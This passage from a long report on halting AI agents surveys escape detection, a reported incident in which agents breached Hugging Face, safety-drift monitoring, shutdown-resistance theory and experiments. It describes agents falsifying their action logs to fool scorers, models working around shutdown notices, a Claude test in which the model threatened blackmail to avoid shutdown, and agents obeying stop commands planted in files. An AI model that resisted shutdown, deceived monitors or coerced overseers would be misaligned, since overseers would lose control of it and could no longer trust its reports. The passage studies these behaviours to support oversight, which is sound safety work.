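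Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues found the same separation more generally in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), for which they interviewed 14 experts in security, intelligence and AI about how outsiders might detect an AI system that has escaped human control. The experts were most confident in watching network traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models. But the cloud providers who could watch this traffic are not the people who monitor AI for safety, so Bollinger and colleagues propose formal data-sharing arrangements between the two groups. Watching for connections to an outside model provider would have helped little in July, because OpenAI was running its own models. The proposal suits agents whose operators rent a model from somebody else, and nobody has yet tested it on a real incident.

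OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. Its monitoring software should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI is also building software to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page, and tools to halt every run of a given kind at once.

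An hour's delay would have been short enough in July, when the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. In the purchasing system, at ten payments a minute, the same delay would let 600 payments go out. The rule also does not cover what happened on 27 June, when the staff did not doubt that the activity was real but thought it did not call for a stop. OpenAI is still working out which kinds of behaviour should trigger which response.

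### Harm that builds up in small steps

Sometimes no single action justifies a stop. Suppose each weekly order for bearings is 2% larger than the last, and the gateway blocks any order more than 5% larger than the one before. It never blocks anything, and after 35 weeks the order has doubled. If the gateway instead compared every order with the first and allowed increases of up to 20%, it would block the tenth increase.

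*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studies this problem in single agents. In its example, an agent asked to summarise customer feedback for a team reads the customers' emails, saves them to a file and sends the summary in a message that also contains the customers' personal data. Each step looks reasonable, but together they leak data.

The experiment ran Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on 40 simulated office tasks, for a total of 357 runs. After each step, software recorded the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. Fixed rules turned these three facts into a risk level: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent reached the "violated" level if, for example, it had read sensitive data and then sent an email, which it could not take back.

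From these runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated a *Markov chain*, a table of the chances of moving from each level to any other in one step. An agent at the mild level had a 13% chance of committing a violation in its next step and a 46% chance of doing so within five steps. The risk depended heavily on the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs that ended in a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
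| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 |

In communication tasks, an agent that had reached only the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. Someone who waits for an alarming step before stopping such an agent will probably act too late.

The chain also implies that any agent left running forever will eventually commit a violation, because the model is designed with some risk of getting worse at every level and no way back from the last. A 1% risk per step compounds to about 63% over 100 steps. But real agents usually finish their task and stop, as Dhodapkar and Pishori point out.

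Their monitor looks up the risk for the agent's current level and kind of task, and intervenes if the risk exceeds a threshold. On 72 test runs, it caught 36 of the 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 53% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38% of the safe runs. Giving it the three most recent actions raised those figures to 58% and 47%, so it flagged more runs of both kinds without getting much better at distinguishing them.

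The monitor's results are less impressive than they look, because a rule that never watched the agent would have scored about as well. Raising the alarm at the start of every communication or data-handling task would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full set of runs and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe ones. The monitor also cannot read the text of an email, so it may count an agent as a violator even if the agent carefully removed the personal data.

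Violations were also far more common in the experiment than they would probably be in an ordinary company. If 1% of tasks ended in a violation, the same error rates would produce about 95 correct alarms and 1,170 false ones per 10,000 tasks.

In the most useful part of the design, a company keeps a running record of what each agent has read and used, and applies a rule to it. This requires no predictions, so it does not depend on those scores. For example, a gateway could block an agent that handles purchasing from emailing outsiders once the agent has opened the file of suppliers' bank details.

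*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses "safety drift" differently, to describe agents that refuse a malicious request in words and later start carrying it out. This happens because the refusal is only text, and the program around the model keeps prompting it for the next step. To prevent this, the program should end the task when the model refuses. Until it does, a controller who reads a refusal in the log cannot assume that the danger has passed.

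### When the system writes the evidence

Agents in the Hugging Face incident also tried to falsify the records of their actions. They were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and neither OpenAI nor METR found much sign that they were trying to deceive people. Some succeeded in making a record show one action while they took another. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied. All of these entries were small, obvious tests, but a skilful forgery would be much harder to find.

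OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR.

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so it left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR saw no specific case of the model lying, but could not rule it out. A responder with 30 minutes to decide on a pause will have to rely even more heavily on such summaries.

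Developers also place much hope in evidence from the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. OpenAI reports that the agents were highly explicit there about their attempts at deception. It says that its present system for monitoring this reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and it wants to extend the system to wherever a model has tools. The claim is plausible, since METR quotes agents reasoning openly about faking their records. But OpenAI made it in hindsight, about an incident it had studied closely, and METR did not check it.

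Whether models keep reasoning so openly depends on how developers train them. METR suspects the agents ignored the possibility that a scorer would read their reasoning partly because OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating could teach it to cheat without mentioning it. Models can also leave things out of their reasoning without any such pressure. In tests Anthropic published the same year, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

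A controller therefore has good reason to stop an agent whose reasoning describes a plan to cheat, but innocent-looking reasoning is only a weak reason to let an agent continue. When the reasoning looks innocent, the bank's statement and the clerk's count of the bearings are better evidence, because no purchasing worker can edit them.

### People who know and do not act

People may fail to stop something even when they have good evidence that they should. If an airliner is too fast or too high shortly before landing, pilots call the approach unstable, and airlines' rules generally require them to break it off and climb away, which is called a *go-around*. The pilots can read the instruments, need nobody's permission, and are trained in the manoeuvre. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent aviation safety group, reported in 2017 that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a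 go-around.

Nearly all the unstable approaches that pilots continue end in a safe landing, which is probably why pilots so often break the rule to go around. If one unstable approach in a thousand led to an accident, a pilot who continued 20 of them would have a 98% chance of never having an accident, and every safe landing would make the next approach seem less risky. Each go-around, however, uses fuel and time, and perhaps requires an awkward explanation to the passengers. People who supervise an AI system can also come to see continuing as less risky when nothing goes wrong at first. After OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June, a week passed before the agents brought down the software service.

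In the Boston escalator death, according to Perez, two riders pulled briefly at the trapped man and then moved on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. The riders had noticed the harm, and the machine causing it was in front of them, but they did not press the stop button, probably because it did not occur to them that they could stop the escalator. General indifference is an unlikely explanation, since a study of security-camera footage that Perez cites found that at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts.

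Office workers can make the same mistake. The clerk in the warehouse may start ringing suppliers to cancel the bearing orders one at a time. If each call takes two minutes, the system sends another 20 payments while she cancels one order. Ringing the person who can close the gateway would do far more good, but she can only do that if somebody has told her that such a person exists.

### Automatic triggers

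The record of go-arounds is strong evidence for using triggers that act without waiting for a person. An automatic trigger works at one in the morning, and it works the same way the thousandth time as the first. Nobody has to find the courage to act or defend the decision afterwards. If the alert of 27 June had ended the evaluation automatically, OpenAI would at least have had to decide whether to restart it.

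Whoever sets the threshold takes over much of the judgement, often months in advance and without knowing the circumstances. Dhodapkar and Pishori call the threshold a policy decision, and suggest more caution for a medical agent than for a coding assistant. With thresholds between about 40% and 50%, their monitor caught over 90% of violations and flagged fewer than 15% of safe runs. To calculate the best threshold, someone must first decide how bad a missed violation is compared with a false alarm.

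A small change to a threshold can remove a stop. The manufacturer's payment gateway closes after more than 40 payments in five minutes. Suppose an engineer, tired of interruptions during a busy season, raises the limit to 60. The bearings fault produces ten payments a minute, or 50 in five minutes, so it would never trigger the stop. The engineer has in effect decided that the company will tolerate this fault, and the purchasing manager, who holds the formal authority, may not know that the limit changed.

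Exceptions raise the same problem. A trigger that stopped every evaluation that showed suspicious network activity would probably go off constantly during hacking tests, so whoever set it up would be tempted to exempt those tests. Exempting them would repeat the mistake the staff made on 27 June, but earlier and with less information.

Triggers are still worth having, because people can choose a threshold calmly in advance, write it down and test it against past faults. The objection concerns who may change the threshold. The manager should have to approve any new limit, and the engineer should tell her in plain terms which faults it would let through. She should also be free to stop the system when no alarm has gone off, since a trigger responds only to what somebody thought to measure.

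The manager also keeps more of the judgement if the trigger only holds payments until she releases or cancels them. The threshold then determines when she must decide, and she still decides with the facts in front of her. This works only where a pause is safe and not too disruptive, which is true of paying for bearings but not of landing an aircraft.

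## Whether the AI system leaves the stop alone

Suppose the purchasing manager notices the bearings fault, has enough evidence to act and orders a stop. If a worker can still change the payment gateway's settings, or talk a colleague into reopening it, the stop lasts only as long as the worker leaves it alone. *Shutdown resistance* is when an AI system acts in a way that prevents or delays its own interruption. Researchers have studied it with mathematical models of agents that pursue a goal and with experiments on language models. The mathematics shows what an agent with certain preferences would do, but only an experiment can show whether a particular language model does it.

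### Why an agent with a goal might resist

A robot sent out for coffee fails if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling its off switch helps with the errand. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The argument doesn't depend on the robot fearing death or being programmed to want to survive. It seems to apply to almost any agent, because staying on helps with almost any task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this pattern *instrumental convergence*, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones.

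Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent usually has several goals. A purchasing worker may have instructions both to buy parts cheaply and to follow the manager's orders. Ignoring a stop helps it buy parts but disobeys her orders, so what it does depends on how it weighs the two. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to human extinction, which would also ruin most of the goals they might have. He is right that this claim needs further premises, but a company already has a problem if its workers put finishing an order ahead of the manager's stop for even ten minutes.

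In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley turned the informal argument into three theorems. Suppose an agent values continuing to run at 10 and being shut down at 2, and expects a 50% chance that somebody will press its shutdown button. Leaving the button alone is worth 6 on average. If the agent can cut that chance to 10%, interfering is worth 9.2, so it interferes. An agent that valued shutdown more than running would press the button itself, so only an agent that is exactly indifferent between the two has no reason to touch it.

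Thornley also showed that a useful agent can seldom be indifferent about shutting down. Suppose an agent is indifferent between shutting down and buying a batch of bearings for €1,000, and also between shutting down and buying the same batch for €900. If it can rank any two outcomes (or call them equal) and its rankings are consistent, it must be indifferent between paying €1,000 and paying €900, which makes it unfit to do purchasing. The remaining theorem shows that the more an agent values distant results, the more it will sacrifice now to control the shutdown button.

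The theorem about interference has six assumptions. Most are standard in decision theory, such as that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Thorstad disputes one that is more specific to this problem, which is that the agent cares only about the outcomes of its choices and not about whether it interfered with the button to reach them. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. People also seldom give an order to stop without a reason, so an agent that cares what people want should see continuing as a worse option once it receives the order.

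This reply works for agents that care what people want and interpret the order correctly. It is still unclear whether training produces such agents, so the theorems are perhaps most useful as a list of assumptions that a designer could try to make false.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) argue that whether a trained agent accepts shutdown is largely a matter of chance. An agent may learn any of the many goals that would have produced good behaviour in training, and their model treats these goals as equally likely. For each goal that favours shutdown in an unfamiliar situation, swapping two rewards gives an equally likely goal that favours staying on. If each such goal allows nine different swaps, the chance that the agent favours shutdown is at most one in ten. Thorstad replies that trained systems generalise from what they have learned. A model that declines to steal a garden snake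 will very probably decline to steal an albino one, even if no albino snake appeared in its training. He seems right that the assumption of equal likelihood is implausible, although generalisation doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the right lesson about stops.

### Learning from being interrupted

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruption without knowing that a stop switch exists. Suppose it earns 10 points for each purchase it completes with supplier A and 7 for each with supplier B, and its manager halts half of its negotiations with A but none with B. If the agent counts each halted negotiation as zero points, its average for A falls to 5, so it starts buying from B instead.

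Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They treat an interruption as something that temporarily forces the agent to behave differently, and call an agent *safely interruptible* if it still learns what would have been best without interruptions. Some common methods already have this property. *Q-learning*, for example, values a step by the best action that could follow it, rather than the one that did. With this method, the worker would value a negotiation with A at 10 points, however often the manager cuts one short. The result assumes that interruptions are infrequent enough for the agent to get the undisturbed experience it needs to learn. It shows that interruptions need not distort learning, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues note in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), but it does not show that an agent which understands its off switch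 will leave it alone.

Agents that learn at the same time can also learn from one another's interruptions. Suppose one worker buys bearings and another buys the housings they fit into. Whenever the manager halts the first, the second is left with housings it can't use. The second may learn to avoid joint orders, or to buy in a way that makes a halt less likely, even though nobody has interrupted it.

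El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues found in 2017 that Orseau and Armstrong's definition does not carry over easily to systems with many agents. They proposed *dynamic safe interruptibility*, which requires that interruptions not change how the agents' estimates develop. If every agent observes what the others do, fairly mild conditions on the learning method are enough to meet this definition. If each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings, those conditions are not enough, but the agents can still meet the definition if they can detect interruptions and discard the experience affected by them. This requires a reliable signal to every agent whenever anyone halts one of them. Such a signal may be as hard to deliver as the stop itself when the agents run across two clouds and a supplier's machines.

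### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* examines when an agent would have a positive reason to keep its off switch working. A robot considering an action can act at once, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

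Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits and the human never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot leaves the switch alone because it can learn from the human's decision whether the action is good. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to bypass her.

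People do make mistakes. If the human errs at a rate e in both directions, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This exceeds 4 only while e is below one third. The threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Highest error rate at which the robot waits |
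|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | about 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | about 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A purchasing manager with 15 seconds for each order surely errs more than 2% of the time. A robot that is 99% confident would therefore bypass her, and it would reason the same way even if its confidence were mistaken.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make an assumption more favorable to the human, that people err less when more is at stake. Under one setting of their formula, the human blocks 27% of the good actions but allows only 12% of the bad ones, and waiting is still worth about 5.4. They also accept that ignoring a human can be right, as when a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

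The obvious remedy is to make agents less certain, and some evidence suggests they need to be. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) simulated robots that had to learn what a human wanted from 30 of her choices, some of them mistaken. Across 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred to her, while robots that also tracked the uncertainty in their estimates sometimes did.

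The same study criticises the usual way of training language models on human preferences, in which people must say which of two answers is better even when they can't compare them. Their choices then look inconsistent, and a robot that has no uncertainty concludes that it should not defer to them.

Too much doubt, however, makes an agent useless. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that a robot that is too certain about a human it considers irrational has little reason to let her switch it off, while a very uncertain one asks too often to be of much help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, which is a problem for general-purpose agents because they have many.

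The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot has other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and decide for itself. The robot may also know things that she doesn't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a version of the game in which private information can lead even an agent that shares the human's goals to resist shutdown. For example, a worker that knows a supplier will close tomorrow may correctly predict that the manager, who has not heard, would mistakenly block an urgent order.

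An agent of this kind defers to a human only while it judges her competent enough. The manager's decision to stop it is then only advice, and she loses her authority once the agent's opinion of her judgement falls below the threshold. An expert might sensibly treat a toddler this way, but it does not give the manager effective authority.

### Preserving the stop in sub-agents

In 2015, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues described what would make an agent accept correction, and called this property *corrigibility*. In their account, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, and tends to repair safety measures that break. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes, and ensures they can do the same with any sub-agents or successors it creates.

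The requirement about sub-agents matters most in a distributed system. In the earlier example, 40 workers and two generations of sub-agents totaled 400 agents. Suppose an obedient parent produces an obedient sub-agent 95% of the time, and a disobedient parent never does. Even if all 40 workers are obedient, about 29 of the 400 agents will be disobedient.

An agent can meet every other requirement on the list and still fail to leave the stop alone. One early proposal was to adjust an agent's goals so that it was exactly indifferent to being switched off. Such an agent has no reason to resist being switched off, but it also has no reason to build an off switch into its sub-agents, and it has a reason to leave the switch out if including it would make them slightly slower. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) likewise criticizes techniques based on indifference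 and safe interruptibility for failing to ensure honesty or inheritance.

### Building deference into an agent's goals

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt (2023) gave three conditions under which a person can expect to be no worse off for using an agent. *Obedience* means that the agent is certain to shut down when she orders it to. *Vigilance* means that she orders a shutdown whenever, on the information she has, stopping looks better than continuing. *Caution* means that an immediate shutdown does no harm on average. Nayebi objects that the approach needs an explicit account of what the human values, which nobody has. Vigilance is also hard for people, given that pilots break off only about 3% of unstable approaches. Caution fails for a chemical plant that an abrupt halt would endanger.

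Nayebi instead gives the agent five scores: for deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Deference has a large enough weight that no success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. Suppose task scores run from −10 to 10 and the weights, in that order, are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1. Acting without permission changes the deference score from +1 to −1, which lowers the total by 2 × 73 = 146 points. The most the agent could gain from better scores for truth, impact and the task together is 84 + 41 + 20 = 145, so it waits for permission.

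The proof is sound for an agent built this way. In the single-step version, though, the best policy is to wait for the human before every action. The manager would again have 15 seconds for each order, and an agent gains little safety by deferring to someone who approves orders without checking them. Nayebi acknowledges that obedience alone doesn't make an agent beneficial, and he connects the two by assuming that the human is vigilant. He also extends the results to agents that create other agents and to scores that the agent has learned imperfectly, where small errors leave only a small chance of failure. However, today's language models do not have five separate scores whose weights an engineer can set, so a company can't just apply this design to a model it rents.

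Benavoli and colleagues give *lexical priority* to the shutdown order, which means that the agent rules out every option that disobeys the order before it compares the rest on the task. A dictionary sorts words in a similar way, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same. A finite bonus for obedience would work less well, because a large enough reward for the task could outweigh it. The preference must also depend on the order, so that the agent favours shutting down when told to shut down and staying on when told to stay on. Otherwise, the agent might cause its own shutdown or ignore a request for one.

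Benavoli and colleagues point out that an agent can hardly learn lexical priority from examples of human choices, because the examples would have to include plenty of cases in which people gave up something valuable to obey a stop. Lexical priority also governs only what the agent chooses, so it can't by itself cancel jobs on a supplier's machines or bring a half-finished payment to a safe state. It also matters much more who gave the order when a stop has this priority.

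Thornley has proposed an agent that ranks two outcomes only if it runs for the same length of time in both. It therefore has no preference between a long run and a short one, and no reason to prolong its own. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in small grid games, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game longer. The trained agents chose between the long and short games almost at random, and played well in whichever they chose.

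Thorstad says this training greatly reduces performance. If an agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one, an ordinary agent always lengthens the game and gets two, while the trained agent averages 1.5. The loss may be small for a purchasing worker, because its job seldom depends on how long it runs. It would be larger for a robot that has to recharge its own battery to finish its work.

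One unusual proposal is to make shutdown the AI system's main goal. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, imagines a system inside two nested enclosures, with a shutdown button between them. The inner enclosure is deliberately weak, so that a system with dangerous abilities can get out and press the button, achieving its main goal by shutting itself down. A less capable system can't reach the button, so it pursues its secondary goal of being useful.

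Conitzer states the assumptions a proof would need. Every dangerous ability must also give the system an easier way to reach the button. Developers must test systems in small enough steps that one can reach the button before any system becomes dangerous. That system must then press it at once, and the developers must stop building stronger ones. The last assumption looks the weakest, because a company whose expensive new system keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner enclosure until the system stays on, which removes the safeguard. Conitzer raises this objection himself and adds that a system might do damage to ensure its own shutdown, or switch itself off years later, when people depend on it.

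### What language models do when told to stop

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen language models work through a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer more problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. In the most extreme condition, the rate reached 97%.

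The rates depended heavily on the instructions. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown came before anything else. Benavoli and colleagues point out that, strangely, most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the *system prompt*, where developers put their standing rules and would naturally put this one, than when it was in the user's message.

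*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, tested newer models on more ordinary work. The researchers inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents at work and noted how a model responded. They used seven models and three sources of recordings: repairs to real software, tasks on a computer's command line, and conversations between developers and a coding assistant. The six kinds of request ranged from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the budget was nearly used up. Each model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its trusted operator.

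Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests during software repairs, 3.6% during command-line tasks and 1.4% in developer conversations. The rates varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small open model, failed to comply with 11.7% of requests during command-line tasks and 18.2% of plain requests in developer conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings.

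If each of 40 independent workers had a 1.4% chance of continuing to run after a stop, at least one would still be running in about 43% of emergencies. With a 0.1% chance, that would happen in about 4%.

Non-compliance was also easy to miss. When the models failed to comply during the software and command-line tasks, they usually issued the next command without refusing or asking for a delay. An operator who searched the logs for refusals would have found only 17% of the failures in software repairs and 29% in command-line tasks.

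Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The estimates averaged about 95% for software repairs and 98% for command-line tasks. For developer conversations the average was 79%, close to the 81% that the same two models gave transcripts of real use. The tested models did not resist markedly more in the developer conversations, which were harder to recognise as tests. This is mildly reassuring, although the three settings differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

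The experiment measured only how a model responded to a request it had already received, so a model that persuaded its operator never to make the request would have scored perfectly. Thorstad recounts a test by Anthropic in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude then threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Such scenarios are contrived, but they involve resistance that counting ignored requests cannot detect.

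Biyani and colleagues also did not test whether a model would protect another model from being stopped. Potter, Crispino and colleagues examine this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). The question is important for any company whose orchestrator runs on a language model. If the manager's stop has to pass through the orchestrator, how the orchestrator acts towards the workers matters more than whether the workers would have obeyed.

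### Self-preservation, unfinished work or confusion

Researchers disagree about why models resist being stopped. The models may have something like a drive to keep running, they may be trying to finish the task, or they may have misunderstood what their operators want.

The best evidence that confusion explains the resistance comes from Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who re-examined Schlatter and colleagues' experiment in 2025. According to Thorstad, they strengthened the request and told three leading models to comply by asking for the next problem as usual. Resistance disappeared, even when they told the models that the shutdown would wipe them and make way for a more capable system. A model trying to survive should have resisted more. Under the original notice, the models were instructed to finish the problems but told they would not be able to, and it was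 not clear which took priority.

Biyani and colleagues found that 61% of the failures to comply in developer conversations came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine, so confusion doesn't explain all of them. Some models then said that they were putting the task first or had nearly finished. When Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was warned to stop because of the budget, it treated the warning as a reason to hurry. In all three settings, models failed to comply least often when a message said that the team had cancelled the task. If models were mainly trying to stay on, the cancellation should have made little difference. These explanations deserve some caution because a separate model sorted the stated reasons into categories, and in software repairs models gave no reason for about half of their failures.

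For today's models, unfinished work and unclear instructions therefore explain the results better than a drive to survive. This is only partly reassuring, because Russell's robot doesn't care about survival either and resists being switched off so that it can deliver the coffee. Resisting in order to finish a task is close to what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, though the resistance seen so far is mostly mild and easy to correct.

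The remedy depends on the explanation. If models are confused, better wording will help and takes almost no effort. If they put the task first, developers have to train them to prioritize stops, and companies can make a stop more effective by also cancelling the task. A drive to survive would be much harder to deal with, since a model that had one might comply in small matters and resist only when it expected to succeed.

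### Agents that stop for anyone

An agent can also be too easy to stop. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, describes what happened when researchers interacted with AI agents in a live test environment. In one case, a stranger shut down an agent by copying its owner's display name. The agent obeyed, as a corrigible agent should when its owner tells it to stop, but the stranger had no authority over it.

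Biyani and colleagues also measured this in a version of the experiment without signatures, where they hid requests to stop in files and search results that the agent read during its work. Nobody with authority had sent these requests, so stopping was a mistake. The table shows the results for command-line tasks.

| Model | Ignored a genuine stop, signature available | Ignored a genuine stop, no signature | Obeyed a planted stop, no signature |
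|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that ignored the most genuine stops also obeyed the fewest false ones. Qwen and Fable 5 seem to have distrusted any unsigned request. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed almost every genuine stop and most of the false ones. Thirty-two trials per model are too few for exact rates, but the gap between 0 and 26 is too wide to be chance.

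Fable 5 went from ignoring 23% of genuine stops to ignoring none once it could check who had sent them. The trade-off between obeying too little and obeying too much may therefore arise largely because the agent can't identify the sender, a problem a company can fix without retraining the model. Signatures did not fully solve the problem for Qwen, which still ignored 11.7% of stops and often called them suspicious without using the check.

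### What a willing agent adds to an external stop

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) distinguishes methods that limit what a system can do, including shut-off mechanisms, from methods that shape its motivations. He reports general agreement that limits are at best a temporary defence against a superintelligent system. A similar worry led to the conclusion that no stop is certain to hold against a far more capable system.

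An agent that is willing to be stopped makes up for several weaknesses of an external stop. It finishes its current step before it halts, and it doesn't use ways around the stop that the company forgot to close. If it meets Soares and colleagues' full standard, it also reports a broken stop and builds working stops into its sub-agents. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a layer that gives an agent its own reason to protect the parts that make it correctable, and proved that the layer works in a large class of simplified worlds. He warns that hostile forces may still be strong enough to break the layer.

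Nayebi proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility after an attacker has tampered with it. Checks are feasible only over a limited number of steps. An external stop doesn't require such a check, because it doesn't depend on the agent's intentions.

In the earlier example of a system with 30 possible channels, a stop built with ordinary care failed about 45% of the time when the system searched thoroughly for an open channel. Suppose a company's agents are willing to stop in 99% of emergencies and search for a way around the stop in the remaining 1%. Without an external stop, they would carry on in 1% of emergencies, and adding one would reduce that to 1% × 45%, or about 0.45%.

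The company can inspect its gateways, but it can only estimate the 1%. The estimate comes from tests that a model may recognise as tests, and the provider may later replace the model that was tested. If the true figure were 50%, the agents would carry on in more than a fifth of emergencies even with the external stop in place. Good behaviour in tests is therefore a poor reason to relax the gateways.

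## Who may order a stop when control is divided

The manufacturer can close its own gateways, but other companies control much of the rest of its purchasing system. One company runs the model on its servers, two others run the workers on theirs, and a bank holds the money. Each can halt part of the activity, under its own rules and for its own reasons.

### What each party can halt

Six kinds of party usually have some control over an AI agent. The right-hand column shows what would continue in the purchasing system if that party acted alone.

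| Party | What it can halt | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's output, for one customer or for everyone | Outputs that the workers have received but not yet executed, ordinary programs that reorder bolts, and a supplier's agent that uses another model |
| Deployer (the manufacturer) | Its gateways, credentials, orchestrator and workers | Jobs that the supplier's agent has already accepted |
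| Cloud operator | The machines it rents out | The 15 or 25 workers on the other cloud |
| Chip owner, often the cloud operator itself | Particular chips | Work that somebody moves to other chips |
| User, such as a buyer who gave a worker a task | Usually only that task | Every other task, and any orders the task has already placed |
| State | Whatever a company within its jurisdiction can halt, by ordering the company to do so | Anything outside its jurisdiction, and everything else until the company complies |

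The manufacturer should add the bank and the supplier to its own list. The bank can freeze the payment account, and only the supplier can stop jobs that its agent has accepted.

The developer can cut off all 40 workers at once, but it is probably the least able to tell when it should, since it may mistake a surplus of bearings for a good month at the factory. The workers may also keep running after the cut, because companies often set up an orchestrator to switch to another developer's model when the usual one doesn't respond, and the orchestrator can't distinguish a deliberate stop from an outage.

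Users are in the weakest position. Perez imagines an agent that lets an oven overheat while only a child is at home. The child can see the danger but has no account with the system, and the oven has no button that anyone there can press. The warehouse clerk is not much better off. California addressed this problem in its oil refineries after a fire at Chevron's Richmond plant in 2012. Every refinery employee now has the authority to recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. A similar rule would help the clerk if someone on duty had to answer her.

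State powers to stop an industrial activity vary widely in speed. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must first ask a federal court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, when a lawsuit would be impracticable. The EU's Seveso Directive, which covers major industrial hazards, goes further by requiring governments to prohibit the operation of a site whose safety measures are seriously deficient.

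### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

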